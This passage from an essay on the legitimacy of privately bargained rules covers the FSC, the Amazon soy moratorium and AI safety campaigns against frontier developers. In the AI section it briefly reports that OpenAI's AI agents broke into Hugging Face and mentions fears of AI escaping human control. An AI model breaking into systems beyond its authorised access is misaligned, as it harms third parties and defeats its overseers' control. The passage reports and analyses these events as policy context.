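| It aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, put the issue on the legislative agenda | Partly met, since it drew attention to the problem, but its members extended it indefinitely and no law replaced it |

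The legitimacy of a bargained rule depends largely on what counts as a legislature having addressed an issue. Most clearing in the Amazon was illegal, and a buyer who refuses soy from illegally cleared land is supporting a decision that elected legislators made, while one who refuses soy from legally cleared land is overriding such a decision. Cashore's advice to begin by excluding illegal wood or fish therefore avoids most of the democratic objection, but it doesn't protect forests that the law allows people to cut.

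Campaigners might answer that a legislature influenced by landowners has not addressed the issue fairly. That is sometimes true, but a losing side can say it about almost any law, so Hussain's condition would rule out very little if campaigners could decide when it applied.

Hussain exempts shoppers who care only about price and quality from his conditions. He argues that their choices drive exchanges that leave many people better off and nobody worse off, a benefit large enough to justify departing from democratic ideals. Fink and Schubert object that a shopper who fails Hussain's conditions could then act morally by ceasing to care about anyone else and buying whatever is cheapest, which they find implausible. They also point out that motives are a poor guide to effects, because one person's ethical purchase may change nothing, while cheap goods may come from a factory that pollutes a town's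 drinking water.

They also accuse Hussain of contradicting himself. Ordinary shopping changes society by creating new cities and new kinds of work, which should make it subject to democratic conditions, but it also makes people better off, which should exempt it. This criticism is less damaging because Hussain can treat the exemption as an exception to a general rule, and the passages they quote suggest that he does.

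Their point about effects changes the argument more. If power over other people needs justifying, a furniture chain that forces its suppliers to accept lower prices has as much to justify as one that demands certificates. A logger might prefer the demand for a certificate to the lower price. The democratic objection then applies to large buyers in general, and gives no special reason to stop campaigners from influencing how those buyers use their power.

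### Who may hold companies to account

Hussain later turned from shoppers to companies. Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, criticise a well-known proposal by Guido Palazzo and Andreas Scherer to bring corporations into democratic governance alongside other groups. They argue that the proposal treats companies as "supervising authorities" who hold others to account, when companies are supposed to answer to the people they affect. They would exclude companies from policymaking and include only political campaign groups and other organisations that met certain standards of representativeness.

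Under this proposal, the soy traders could have carried out the moratorium but not helped to write it. Greenpeace would have had to show that it was representative, and an association of soy growers might have had at least as good a claim to take part. Campaigners who welcome the exclusion of companies might be uncomfortable with that result.

The proposal also has a practical drawback, because companies accept private rules voluntarily and can refuse rules they had no part in writing. Campaigners could try to use a boycott to force them to accept, but that would rely on the same market power that Hussain wanted to restrain.

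### Three replies to the objection

Defenders of private politics can argue that nobody is obliged to buy from a logger. This is convincing when one buyer acts alone, but less so when many agree. Suppose ten traders of equal size buy all the soy in a district. A farmer refused by one trader can sell to the other nine, but if nine agree to refuse her crop, she must take whatever the tenth offers, even though each of the nine has only declined to buy.

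They can add that legislatures exclude people too. Indonesian loggers had no vote when Austria's parliament raised its tariff on tropical timber. Farmers who must supply coordinates under the EU Deforestation Regulation do not elect the European Parliament, and people who will live near these forests in fifty years have no vote anywhere. Replacing a private rule with an importing country's law would therefore not give foreign producers a say. But this does not make the private rule fair, and foreigners have some protection against states that they lack against companies. Indonesia and Malaysia could protest to Austria under a trade treaty, and Austria withdrew the tariff. The Bolivian logger has no treaty under which to protest to a furniture chain.

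Private rules may be the best available until governments act. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend "market vigilantism" and list threats to withhold purchases alongside political activism and volunteer work as ways to change the world for the better. Matsuo (2023), in a Japanese-language reply to Hussain, defends a more restrained version that still allows ethical consumers more freedom than Hussain does. Matsuo notes the hope that market activism can fill gaps where governments have limited control over multinational companies.

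This reply is strongest where a private rule really is temporary, but "until governments act" can mean a generation. The moratorium lasted almost twenty years, and the Forest Stewardship Council has lasted more than thirty. Hussain can accept much of the reply, because his conditions allow private pressure where the democratic process has not addressed an issue. He adds a duty to seek a law as well, which supports using both routes.

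### Fair procedure, good results and acceptance

A rule can have a claim to legitimacy because the people it affects took part in making it on fair terms, or because it solves a problem they share. Bernstein and Cashore give private rules some support on the second ground, since they describe such rules as spreading where national and international regulation has failed to deal with environmental and social problems. But good results cannot be enough on their own. If they were, Hussain's generous briber would have done nothing wrong.

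These standards can also conflict. The FSC consults more widely than any other scheme in this history, but most careful studies have found that it does little to reduce deforestation. Growers had no vote in the soy moratorium, yet it saved far more forest.

In *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, Bernstein (2011) argues that an institution's legitimacy depends on whether the communities that need to accept its authority do so, and on the wider norms that shape what they find acceptable. He doesn't start from democracy because he thinks that would prejudge what legitimacy requires. *Hard Choices, Soft Law* applies a similar idea to forestry. It lists landowners, forest companies, producers and buyers as the audiences whose acceptance a private scheme needs, with governments playing an indirect part.

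This helps explain which schemes survive, but it answers the democratic objection less well, because an institution can have the acceptance it needs and still treat some people unfairly. The logger with one good buyer may accept certification because refusing would ruin her. Villagers who live beside a certified forest are not on the list of audiences, although several of the FSC's rules are meant to protect them.

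### How the Forest Stewardship Council shares out votes

The FSC has made the most serious attempt to give affected people a say. Its members now vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and those from poorer countries hold the other half, regardless of their numbers. If a chamber had 90 members from richer countries and 30 from poorer ones, each vote from a poorer country would count three times as much.

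The Forest Stewardship Council divides votes equally among economic, social and environmental chambers, and splits each chamber's votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. This prevents timber companies from outvoting environmental and social groups, and members from richer countries from winning a vote alone. It answers the objection that privately bargained rules are undemocratic much better than a private promise by Home Depot does, or than the Marine Stewardship Council, which has no voting members. Many national parliaments give poor or remote regions less protection against being outvoted.

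The Bolivian logger could join the FSC's economic chamber, and a union or a villagers' association could join the social one. But the furniture chain could also join the economic chamber, and the FSC would treat it and the logger as representing the same kind of interest, even though they disagree about who should pay for audits. The logger would also need time and money to follow debates that the chain can pay staff to attend. Members with equal voting weights can still differ in their ability to draft proposals and persuade others.

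Poorer countries hold half the voting power but seem to have less influence than that share suggests, since most certified forest is in Europe and North America. Their votes have evidently not been enough to produce a system that most tropical producers can use, though this does not prove that richer members get their way.

Some members can also put pressure on the FSC by threatening to leave. Timber companies that dislike a decision can switch to an industry label, and campaign groups can damage the FSC's reputation by leaving, as Greenpeace International did in 2018. A village next to a logging concession can't make a comparable threat. Moriarty and Hussain's proposal would remove companies from the economic chamber and so take away their votes, but companies could still leave.

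A vote in the FSC also cannot settle some questions. Auditors in Java could not grant villagers land rights, so the villagers needed a say in their own government's decisions about those rights.

### Brazilian public bodies against the soy moratorium

Brazilian soy growers had no vote on the moratorium, but their elected representatives eventually passed state laws against it. Mato Grosso's *Lei nº 12.709, de 24 de outubro de 2024* denies tax benefits and public land to companies that join agreements restricting farming on land that environmental law does not protect. Rondônia passed a similar law that year. Four left-wing and green parties challenged the Rondônia law in the Supreme Court, calling it a "fiscal punishment" for companies that refused to buy from recently cleared land, according to JUMA's *ADI 7775 (Law against the Soy Moratorium in Rondônia)*.

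The agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house also complained to the federal competition authority, CADE. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against two trade associations and 30 exporters, alleging that competitors had formed a cartel by agreeing on whose soy to refuse. The companies faced fines of up to 20 per cent of a year's turnover. The investigators also ordered the Soy Working Group, which ran the moratorium, to stop its audits, stop sharing information about purchases and remove its documents from the internet.

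That order affected an essential part of the moratorium, because the traders' promise had no detectable effect where nobody could link a cleared field to a farm. CADE's tribunal postponed the order until January 2026. The commissioner in charge of the appeal had wanted it to apply at once, arguing that sharing suppliers' names and sales volumes could weaken competition even if nobody discussed prices.

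An agreement to refuse some soy raises a real competition issue, because it should lower the price that growers of the refused soy can get and may raise the price of the soy that qualifies. But a cartel normally restricts trade to enrich its members, whereas the traders were taking on costs to satisfy customers and campaigners. The case never reached a final decision on this. In November 2025 the Supreme Court suspended all proceedings about the moratorium, including CADE's, until it could rule.

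Mato Grosso's tax law had a quicker effect. A Supreme Court justice suspended it in December 2024 but later allowed its main article to apply from 1 January 2026. The largest traders left the moratorium that month. ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing state incentives worth billions, according to Repórter Brasil (2026).

On 12 August 2026, a Supreme Court majority held that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the cases against it, but let the states withhold benefits from companies that joined (Macia, 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*). Justice Flávio Dino, who proposed this compromise, reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, and that governments need not fit their incentives to companies' wishes. The states must still give companies notice by waiting 90 days or until the following year before removing a benefit.

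The court's president, Edson Fachin, agreed that the moratorium was valid but would have struck down the restrictions, because he thought governments should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three other justices thought CADE should decide whether the moratorium was lawful. Richter's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026) reports that Dino insisted nothing prevented private parties from continuing it. On 21 August, MLex's *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported that CADE's investigators had closed their case.

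As of early December 2026, companies may therefore join the moratorium without breaking competition law, but they risk losing their tax benefits in the states that grow much of the soy. Few are likely to think the risk worthwhile. Sá Pessoa notes that the traders' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any new agreement like it.

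The state defended its law much as campaigners defend private rules. In an earlier opinion in the case, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, Dino summarised the state's argument that the law does not forbid anyone from joining the moratorium and only sets conditions for receiving benefits. The traders could say that they never forbade anyone to clear land and only set conditions for buying soy. If losing a buyer left growers with no real choice, losing billions in tax benefits may have left the traders with none either. Anyone who considers only one of these coercion has to explain the difference.

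The growers can answer that voters elected Mato Grosso's assembly, whereas nobody elected the traders. This gives the state a better claim to decide how to spend its taxes. But the assembly represents only one state, and Brazil's elected federal government had endorsed the moratorium, so the growers' answer does not settle whose wishes about the Amazon should count.

Mato Grosso's law also exempts companies that adopt stricter requirements to comply with the law of the country where they sell. A trader that refuses soy from newly cleared land because the European Union requires it can keep its tax benefits, while one that does so under a voluntary agreement with other traders can lose them. The outcome is the same for the grower, who has no vote in the EU. But for campaigners, the exemption means that a foreign import law can withstand state retaliation that a private promise did not survive.

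## What AI safety campaigns have won from companies and from governments

Campaigners worried about advanced artificial intelligence have begun to use many of the tactics that environmental groups used against Home Depot. They mainly target frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude). Some fear that such systems could escape human control and kill everyone. Others object to job losses, data centres or the companies' politics, and people with these different concerns often attend the same protest.

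### Protests at companies, demands for laws

On 20 October 2026 about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that they were joining a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses, and that they wanted time for the public and Congress to set rules. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched the organiser, a non-profit called Irreplaceable, in August to press for federal legislation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* names the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and a nurses' union among its partners. The campaign is modelled on the 1982 rally in New York's Central Park for a freeze on nuclear weapons, where protesters also directed their demand at governments.

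On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, around a hundred people protested at its headquarters. The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that dozens blocked the doorway and that police arrested four. The protesters wanted lawmakers to regulate the whole industry and to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety group Palisade Research, told the paper that "the next step is for governments to step in". The protest had no obvious effect on the share sale, since the price ended the day at $97.17, up from the $83 the first buyers paid.

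Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end it. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could stop its AI work and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that halted AI development, or California or the federal government could order a halt to recursive self-improvement. The other four conditions were a decline in Callender's health, a better use of his time, a theoretical breakthrough in understanding how agents make decisions, and a collapse of civil infrastructure. TechSpot singles out the warning as something Anthropic could do on its own. The company could also decide by itself to stop its AI work,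 but that would end its business.

The warning is a smaller request than it sounds, because Anthropic has already told investors much the same thing. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). American securities law requires companies to tell investors about major risks, but not to print those risks on their products. Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment on the strike (Davis 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December (Pho 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

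Earlier protesters had asked more of the companies. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day fast outside Anthropic to ask its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Anthropic continued developing it, and Reichstadter was among four people arrested there in November 2026. In March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of marchers, while Futurism reported nearly 200. The marchers wanted each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if the others did. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, thought the pause could be enforced once every company had agreed to it.

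| Action | Target | Main demand | Who could grant it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reichstadter's fast, September 2025 | Anthropic | Stop developing frontier AI | The company |
| QuitGPT boycott, from early 2026 | OpenAI | End its political and military ties | The company |
| Stop the AI Race march, March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Promise a conditional pause | The companies together |
| Irreplaceable walkout, October 2026 | OpenAI, among other sites | Freeze AI development | Congress |
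| Share-sale protest, November 2026 | Anthropic | Ban recursive self-improvement | Lawmakers |
| Callender's fast, from November 2026 | Anthropic | A warning, a halt or a treaty | The company or governments |

All six actions targeted companies, but the three since October demanded a law or would have accepted government action. Six prominent cases are too few to establish a trend, but they show why protesting at a company is a weak way to bargain for a law. The company cannot end the protest by meeting the demand, because only Congress can pass the law. The protesters can still gain press coverage or push the company to lobby for the law. By early December 2026, none of the protests had won its main demand.

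### The QuitGPT boycott

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company, QuitGPT, began with American party politics. Futurism reported in February 2026 that critics of the Trump administration and its immigration enforcement had started the campaign, which urged people to stop using ChatGPT. They objected mainly that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a fund supporting Donald Trump. The campaign aimed to "make CEOs think twice before they get in bed with Trump", according to Townhall. QuitGPT also objected to a tool that the immigration agency ICE used to screen job applicants. One complaint did concern AI regulation. According to Ethical Consumer, Brockman had contributed half of the $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political fund that tries to prevent American states from regulating AI.

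The boycott grew much faster after a dispute over military contracts. In February the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic, which had asked for guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, refused. Hours after the talks broke down, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting "killer robots and mass surveillance", according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*. These serious dangers come from the deliberate use of AI by governments, whereas the San Francisco protesters mostly feared that nobody would be able to control AI.

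QuitGPT's public counter rose from 700,000 in February to 1.5 million around the start of March and 2.5 million within about another week. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, so someone who reposted a message and kept using ChatGPT could be counted. *Raving Against the Machine* later credited the campaign with mobilising over four million people "to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions", a much stronger claim than the counter can support.

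The QuitGPT campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. That would be roughly 4 per cent of OpenAI's individual subscribers, whom Alberto puts at about 35 million in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. If each had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $360 million over a year, or 1.2 per cent of its 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion. Alberto thought even a smaller loss unlikely. In his deliberately drastic scenario, 10 million users leave, one in twenty of them a subscriber, and OpenAI loses $10 million a month, or 0.4 per cent of the target over a year.

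Some people certainly left ChatGPT after the Pentagon deal. The number of Americans deleting the app rose by 295 per cent, and Claude went from 131st place in Apple's App Store at the end of January to first. But a large percentage rise can come from a small base. If 50,000 people normally deleted the app each day, the increase would be about 150,000 a day, when ChatGPT had some 900 million weekly users. Some people who installed Claude may also have kept ChatGPT, since Alberto reports that one in five chatbot users had more than one such app.

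The boycott's effect is also hard to separate from other reasons customers switched. ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent between January 2025 and January 2026, mostly because competitors had improved. The Pentagon dispute also gave Anthropic a great deal of free publicity, and people who disliked OpenAI's deal could have left ChatGPT because of the news without having heard of QuitGPT.

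The QuitGPT boycott did little to slow the development of frontier AI, and wasn't designed to. It recommended some small services that promised more privacy, but also Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic punishes OpenAI for its politics, but the money still goes to a frontier developer, so for anyone who fears the race to build more powerful AI, the move is close to complete leakage. The boycott could help indirectly if companies learned that customers reward restraint, and *Pathways to AGI* takes the rush to Claude as a sign that Anthropic's stated mission and its commercial interests may coincide.

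OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract but changed the wording. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first defended the deal by citing "technical safeguards". Within days he said the company was adding terms against deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms are the clearest concession the backlash produced. QuitGPT deserves only part of the credit, because employees, lawyers and journalists were criticising the contract at the same time.

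Employees also won a dispute with Brockman himself later in the year. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to recount the dispute from June, when managers showed staff a forthcoming post on AI policy. A frontier developer can lose researchers as well as customers, and a few hundred researchers may be harder to replace than a million subscribers.

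### Whether the boycott lasted

ChatGPT kept growing, and in June 2026 it became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That total could hide losses among paying Americans. In July, Makwana's *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026) described a drop in paid subscriptions, but a drop four months after the boycott's peak could have many causes.

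Payment records offer better evidence of how loyal these customers are. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied card spending by 174 million American consumers, of whom only 2.9 per cent had ever paid for a major AI service by April 2026. IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese summary of their study, gives the share of new subscribers who were still paying a year later:

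| Service | Still paying after a year |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | about 45% |
| xAI | about 33% |
| Anthropic | about 30% |
| Google | about 25% |
| Netflix and Spotify | nearly 70% |

These figures do not cover the boycotters, because nobody who switched in March had been a customer for a year by April. Boycotters may also be more loyal than people who switch for a better product. But if they behave like earlier subscribers, most of those who began paying for Claude will have stopped by the spring of 2027.

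Customers who leave so easily are well suited to a boycott because taking part requires little effort. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent price rise would drive away 46 per cent of a service's paying users. But customers also return easily. The share of users who switch to OpenAI or Anthropic, or renew with them, rises by about 25 per cent in the month when either releases a stronger model, so a company that loses subscribers over a contract can win many back with its next product.

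### What companies have promised and withdrawn

Frontier developers had made safety promises well before these protests. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 under which it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. The British and South Korean governments had organised the summit, so diplomacy explains that promise better than pressure on any company does.

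Anthropic removed the main restriction from its policy in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors continued. Fortune (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic promises transparency and matches rivals' safety efforts, but is much less constrained by its own rules. Kaplan's reasoning resembles Robert Reich's argument that a company cannot keep bearing a cost its competitors avoid. Anthropic's promise was more specific than Home Depot's 1999 pledge, but Anthropic dropped it when keeping it might have become expensive.

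OpenAI's record is similar. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. In October 2026 it had paused work on a model and could end the pause whenever it chose. Twenty members of Congress therefore had to write and ask it to keep the pause until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

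The newest concession gives outsiders a closer view of the companies. Anthropic (October 2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

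Unlike forest auditors, these evaluators have no certificate to suspend. METR's staff get access and the right to publish, which can at least make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. Their influence therefore depends on how customers, employees and officials react to what they write.

The protests probably contributed only slightly to these agreements. Protesters had asked for a halt, a warning or a law, and the companies offered evaluators instead, much as the banks had answered campaigners with guidelines they designed themselves. Events inside the companies fit the timing of the agreements better. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei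 wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. This was closer to what the marchers had demanded in March than anything he offered them then. Coxon later spoke at the share-sale protest, so staff dissent and street protest were no longer entirely separate.

### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Campaigners can more plausibly take credit for the laws than for the companies' promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

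The youth-led group Encode and the Secure AI Project were among the bill's sponsors, which in California means outside organisations that help draft and promote a bill. This is direct evidence that campaigners helped bring about the law. They had also learned from a defeat in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Demonstrations at company offices cannot have had much influence, since Reichstadter's fast began only when the bill was close to passing and the others came later.

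The law also shows how private promises can make public rules easier to pass. Developers had already written safety frameworks, so requiring one added little to their costs, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. But legislators also copied a weakness of the promises by letting a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from loosening its policy in February.

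New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Encode campaigned for this law too, and safety groups can plausibly claim to have helped it pass. But the technology companies that lobbied against it got much of what they wanted in the final text.

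The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, largely ignored general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged legislators that year to include them, and national governments began adding them to the text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This timing makes it plausible that the institute had some influence, but ChatGPT's success then gave legislators a far stronger reason to act than any campaign had.

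### The fight over state laws and the suit against OpenAI

In the United States, campaigners have had to defend state AI laws against attempts to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure from a budget bill. The measure would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. AI safety groups had lobbied against it, but so had governors, state attorneys general and child-safety organisations. Given the margin, the vote would probably have gone the same way if any one of these groups had not taken part.

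President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some funding from states that kept them. Campbell describes the order as barring states from enacting AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law that would replace many state AI laws.

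*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described several competing bills in October, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, but Congress had not yet agreed on one. The bill that went furthest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. They announced it on 3 September, so the October walkout cannot have prompted it, though Irreplaceable had begun campaigning in August. Hashim and Irwin also report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House energy and commerce committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. His wording suggests he was responding to the Hugging Face break-in at least as much as to any protest.

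That break-in also led to the strongest legal action so far. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Campaigners had tried to keep the incident in the public eye. In August, demonstrators in pink "AI agent" vests took balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and wished the company a "Happy Rogue Day" (Bishop, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, 2026). Earlier that week, police had ended a two-hour student occupation of the company's Washington lobbying office (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

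There is no direct evidence that these protests led to the suit, and a state has enough reason to sue without them when one company's software breaks into another's computers. By early December the suit was less than three weeks old and had not yet bound OpenAI to anything. It could still produce enforceable limits without a new law, as the suits against slaughterhouses in Pará did, but a settlement with OpenAI would not apply to Anthropic, Google or xAI.

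## Which route suits AI safety campaigns

A promise from one frontier developer does not bind its competitors. Whether campaigners should still press developers depends largely on what they are asking for and on who would replace a company that agreed.

### The argument from farm-animal campaigns

People who favour pressuring AI companies often cite campaigns for farm animals, which have a better record than those for forests. Groups such as The Humane League asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and protested against those that refused. Between 2015 and 2018, almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and caterers promised to stop. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of these campaigns, later counted almost 1,000 companies that had kept their promise, or 88 per cent of those whose deadlines had passed. California and several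 other states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies would have had to change anyway. But the promises had deadlines, and buyers could check whether their suppliers had complied.

Cage-free eggs also cost a predictable amount. If they add 5 million a year to a restaurant chain's bills, Baron and Diermeier's model implies that a campaign threatening 6 million of damage should be enough to make the chain switch. An AI developer that pauses development while its competitors continue, however, could lose its whole market. Even if QuitGPT's own count of cancelled subscriptions is right, OpenAI would lose only about 1 per cent of the revenue it hoped for in 2026. A loss of that size might persuade a company to pay for outside testing, but not to pause for a year.

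Staff may have more influence than customers. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes similar pressure through recruitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top".

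Amodei gives no figures, and competitors will most readily copy practices that don't slow them down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He mainly objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its competitors, and that staying there also draws them into a race to build more powerful systems.

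Still, companies can act while Congress debates. No American law required Anthropic to delay training its next model, but according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company has delayed it by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment.

### Why one company will not stop alone

The case for seeking legislation starts from the race between developers. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to pause. The table shows what each choice is worth to one of them, in invented units.

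| | Competitor pauses | Competitor continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company pauses | 8 | 2 |
| Company continues | 10 | 5 |

The company does better by continuing, whatever its competitor does. Its competitor faces the same choice, so both continue and each gets a payoff of 5, although each would get 8 if both paused. A campaign that could lower the company's payoff by more than 3 would make it pause, but if the campaign reached only that company, the competitor would continue with a larger lead. A law with a penalty above 3 would make both pause.

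A promise to pause if the other does would also lead to the better result, provided each could check on the other. Otherwise either could gain 2 by continuing in secret. Such an agreement may also raise the competition problem that the soy traders faced in Brazil.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects that worry. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the simplest way for the leading developers to avoid superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told companies to stop asking for a waiver from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to accept the discipline of product liability. Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic's delay shows. But that delay lasted six weeks, which is too short to count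 as a pause, and a company that waited much longer could lose its lead.

Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent an accident that could do 10 trillion dollars of damage if the company could pay only 1 trillion. And nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation.

Campaigns can also reward the wrong behaviour. Tyler Johnston, in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, warns that they can easily give companies a reason to look better rather than be better. His example is a campaign whose advertisements attacked developers' safety policies by quoting their leaders' warnings of catastrophe. Such attacks may lead companies to stop speaking openly about the risks, or to publish no safety policy instead of a weak one.

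Johnston, who had campaigned for cage-free eggs, concluded that campaigners should praise companies for partial progress rather than give up on them. He cites Mercy For Animals, which publicly praised the fast-food chain Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare that fell well short of ending cruelty. Others replied that the public ought to know if a developer's leaders think their product might kill everyone. Both points are reasonable, and campaigners could publicise the warning without attacking the company for giving it.

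The companies' most recent joint promise is broad and hard to assess. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord covers most of the leading American developers but demands little of them, and in this it resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment, this kind of scheme weakened support for law the most.

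### Developers that ask for binding rules

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of several developers called for common limits within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and would let the government block training or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

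OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each further step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

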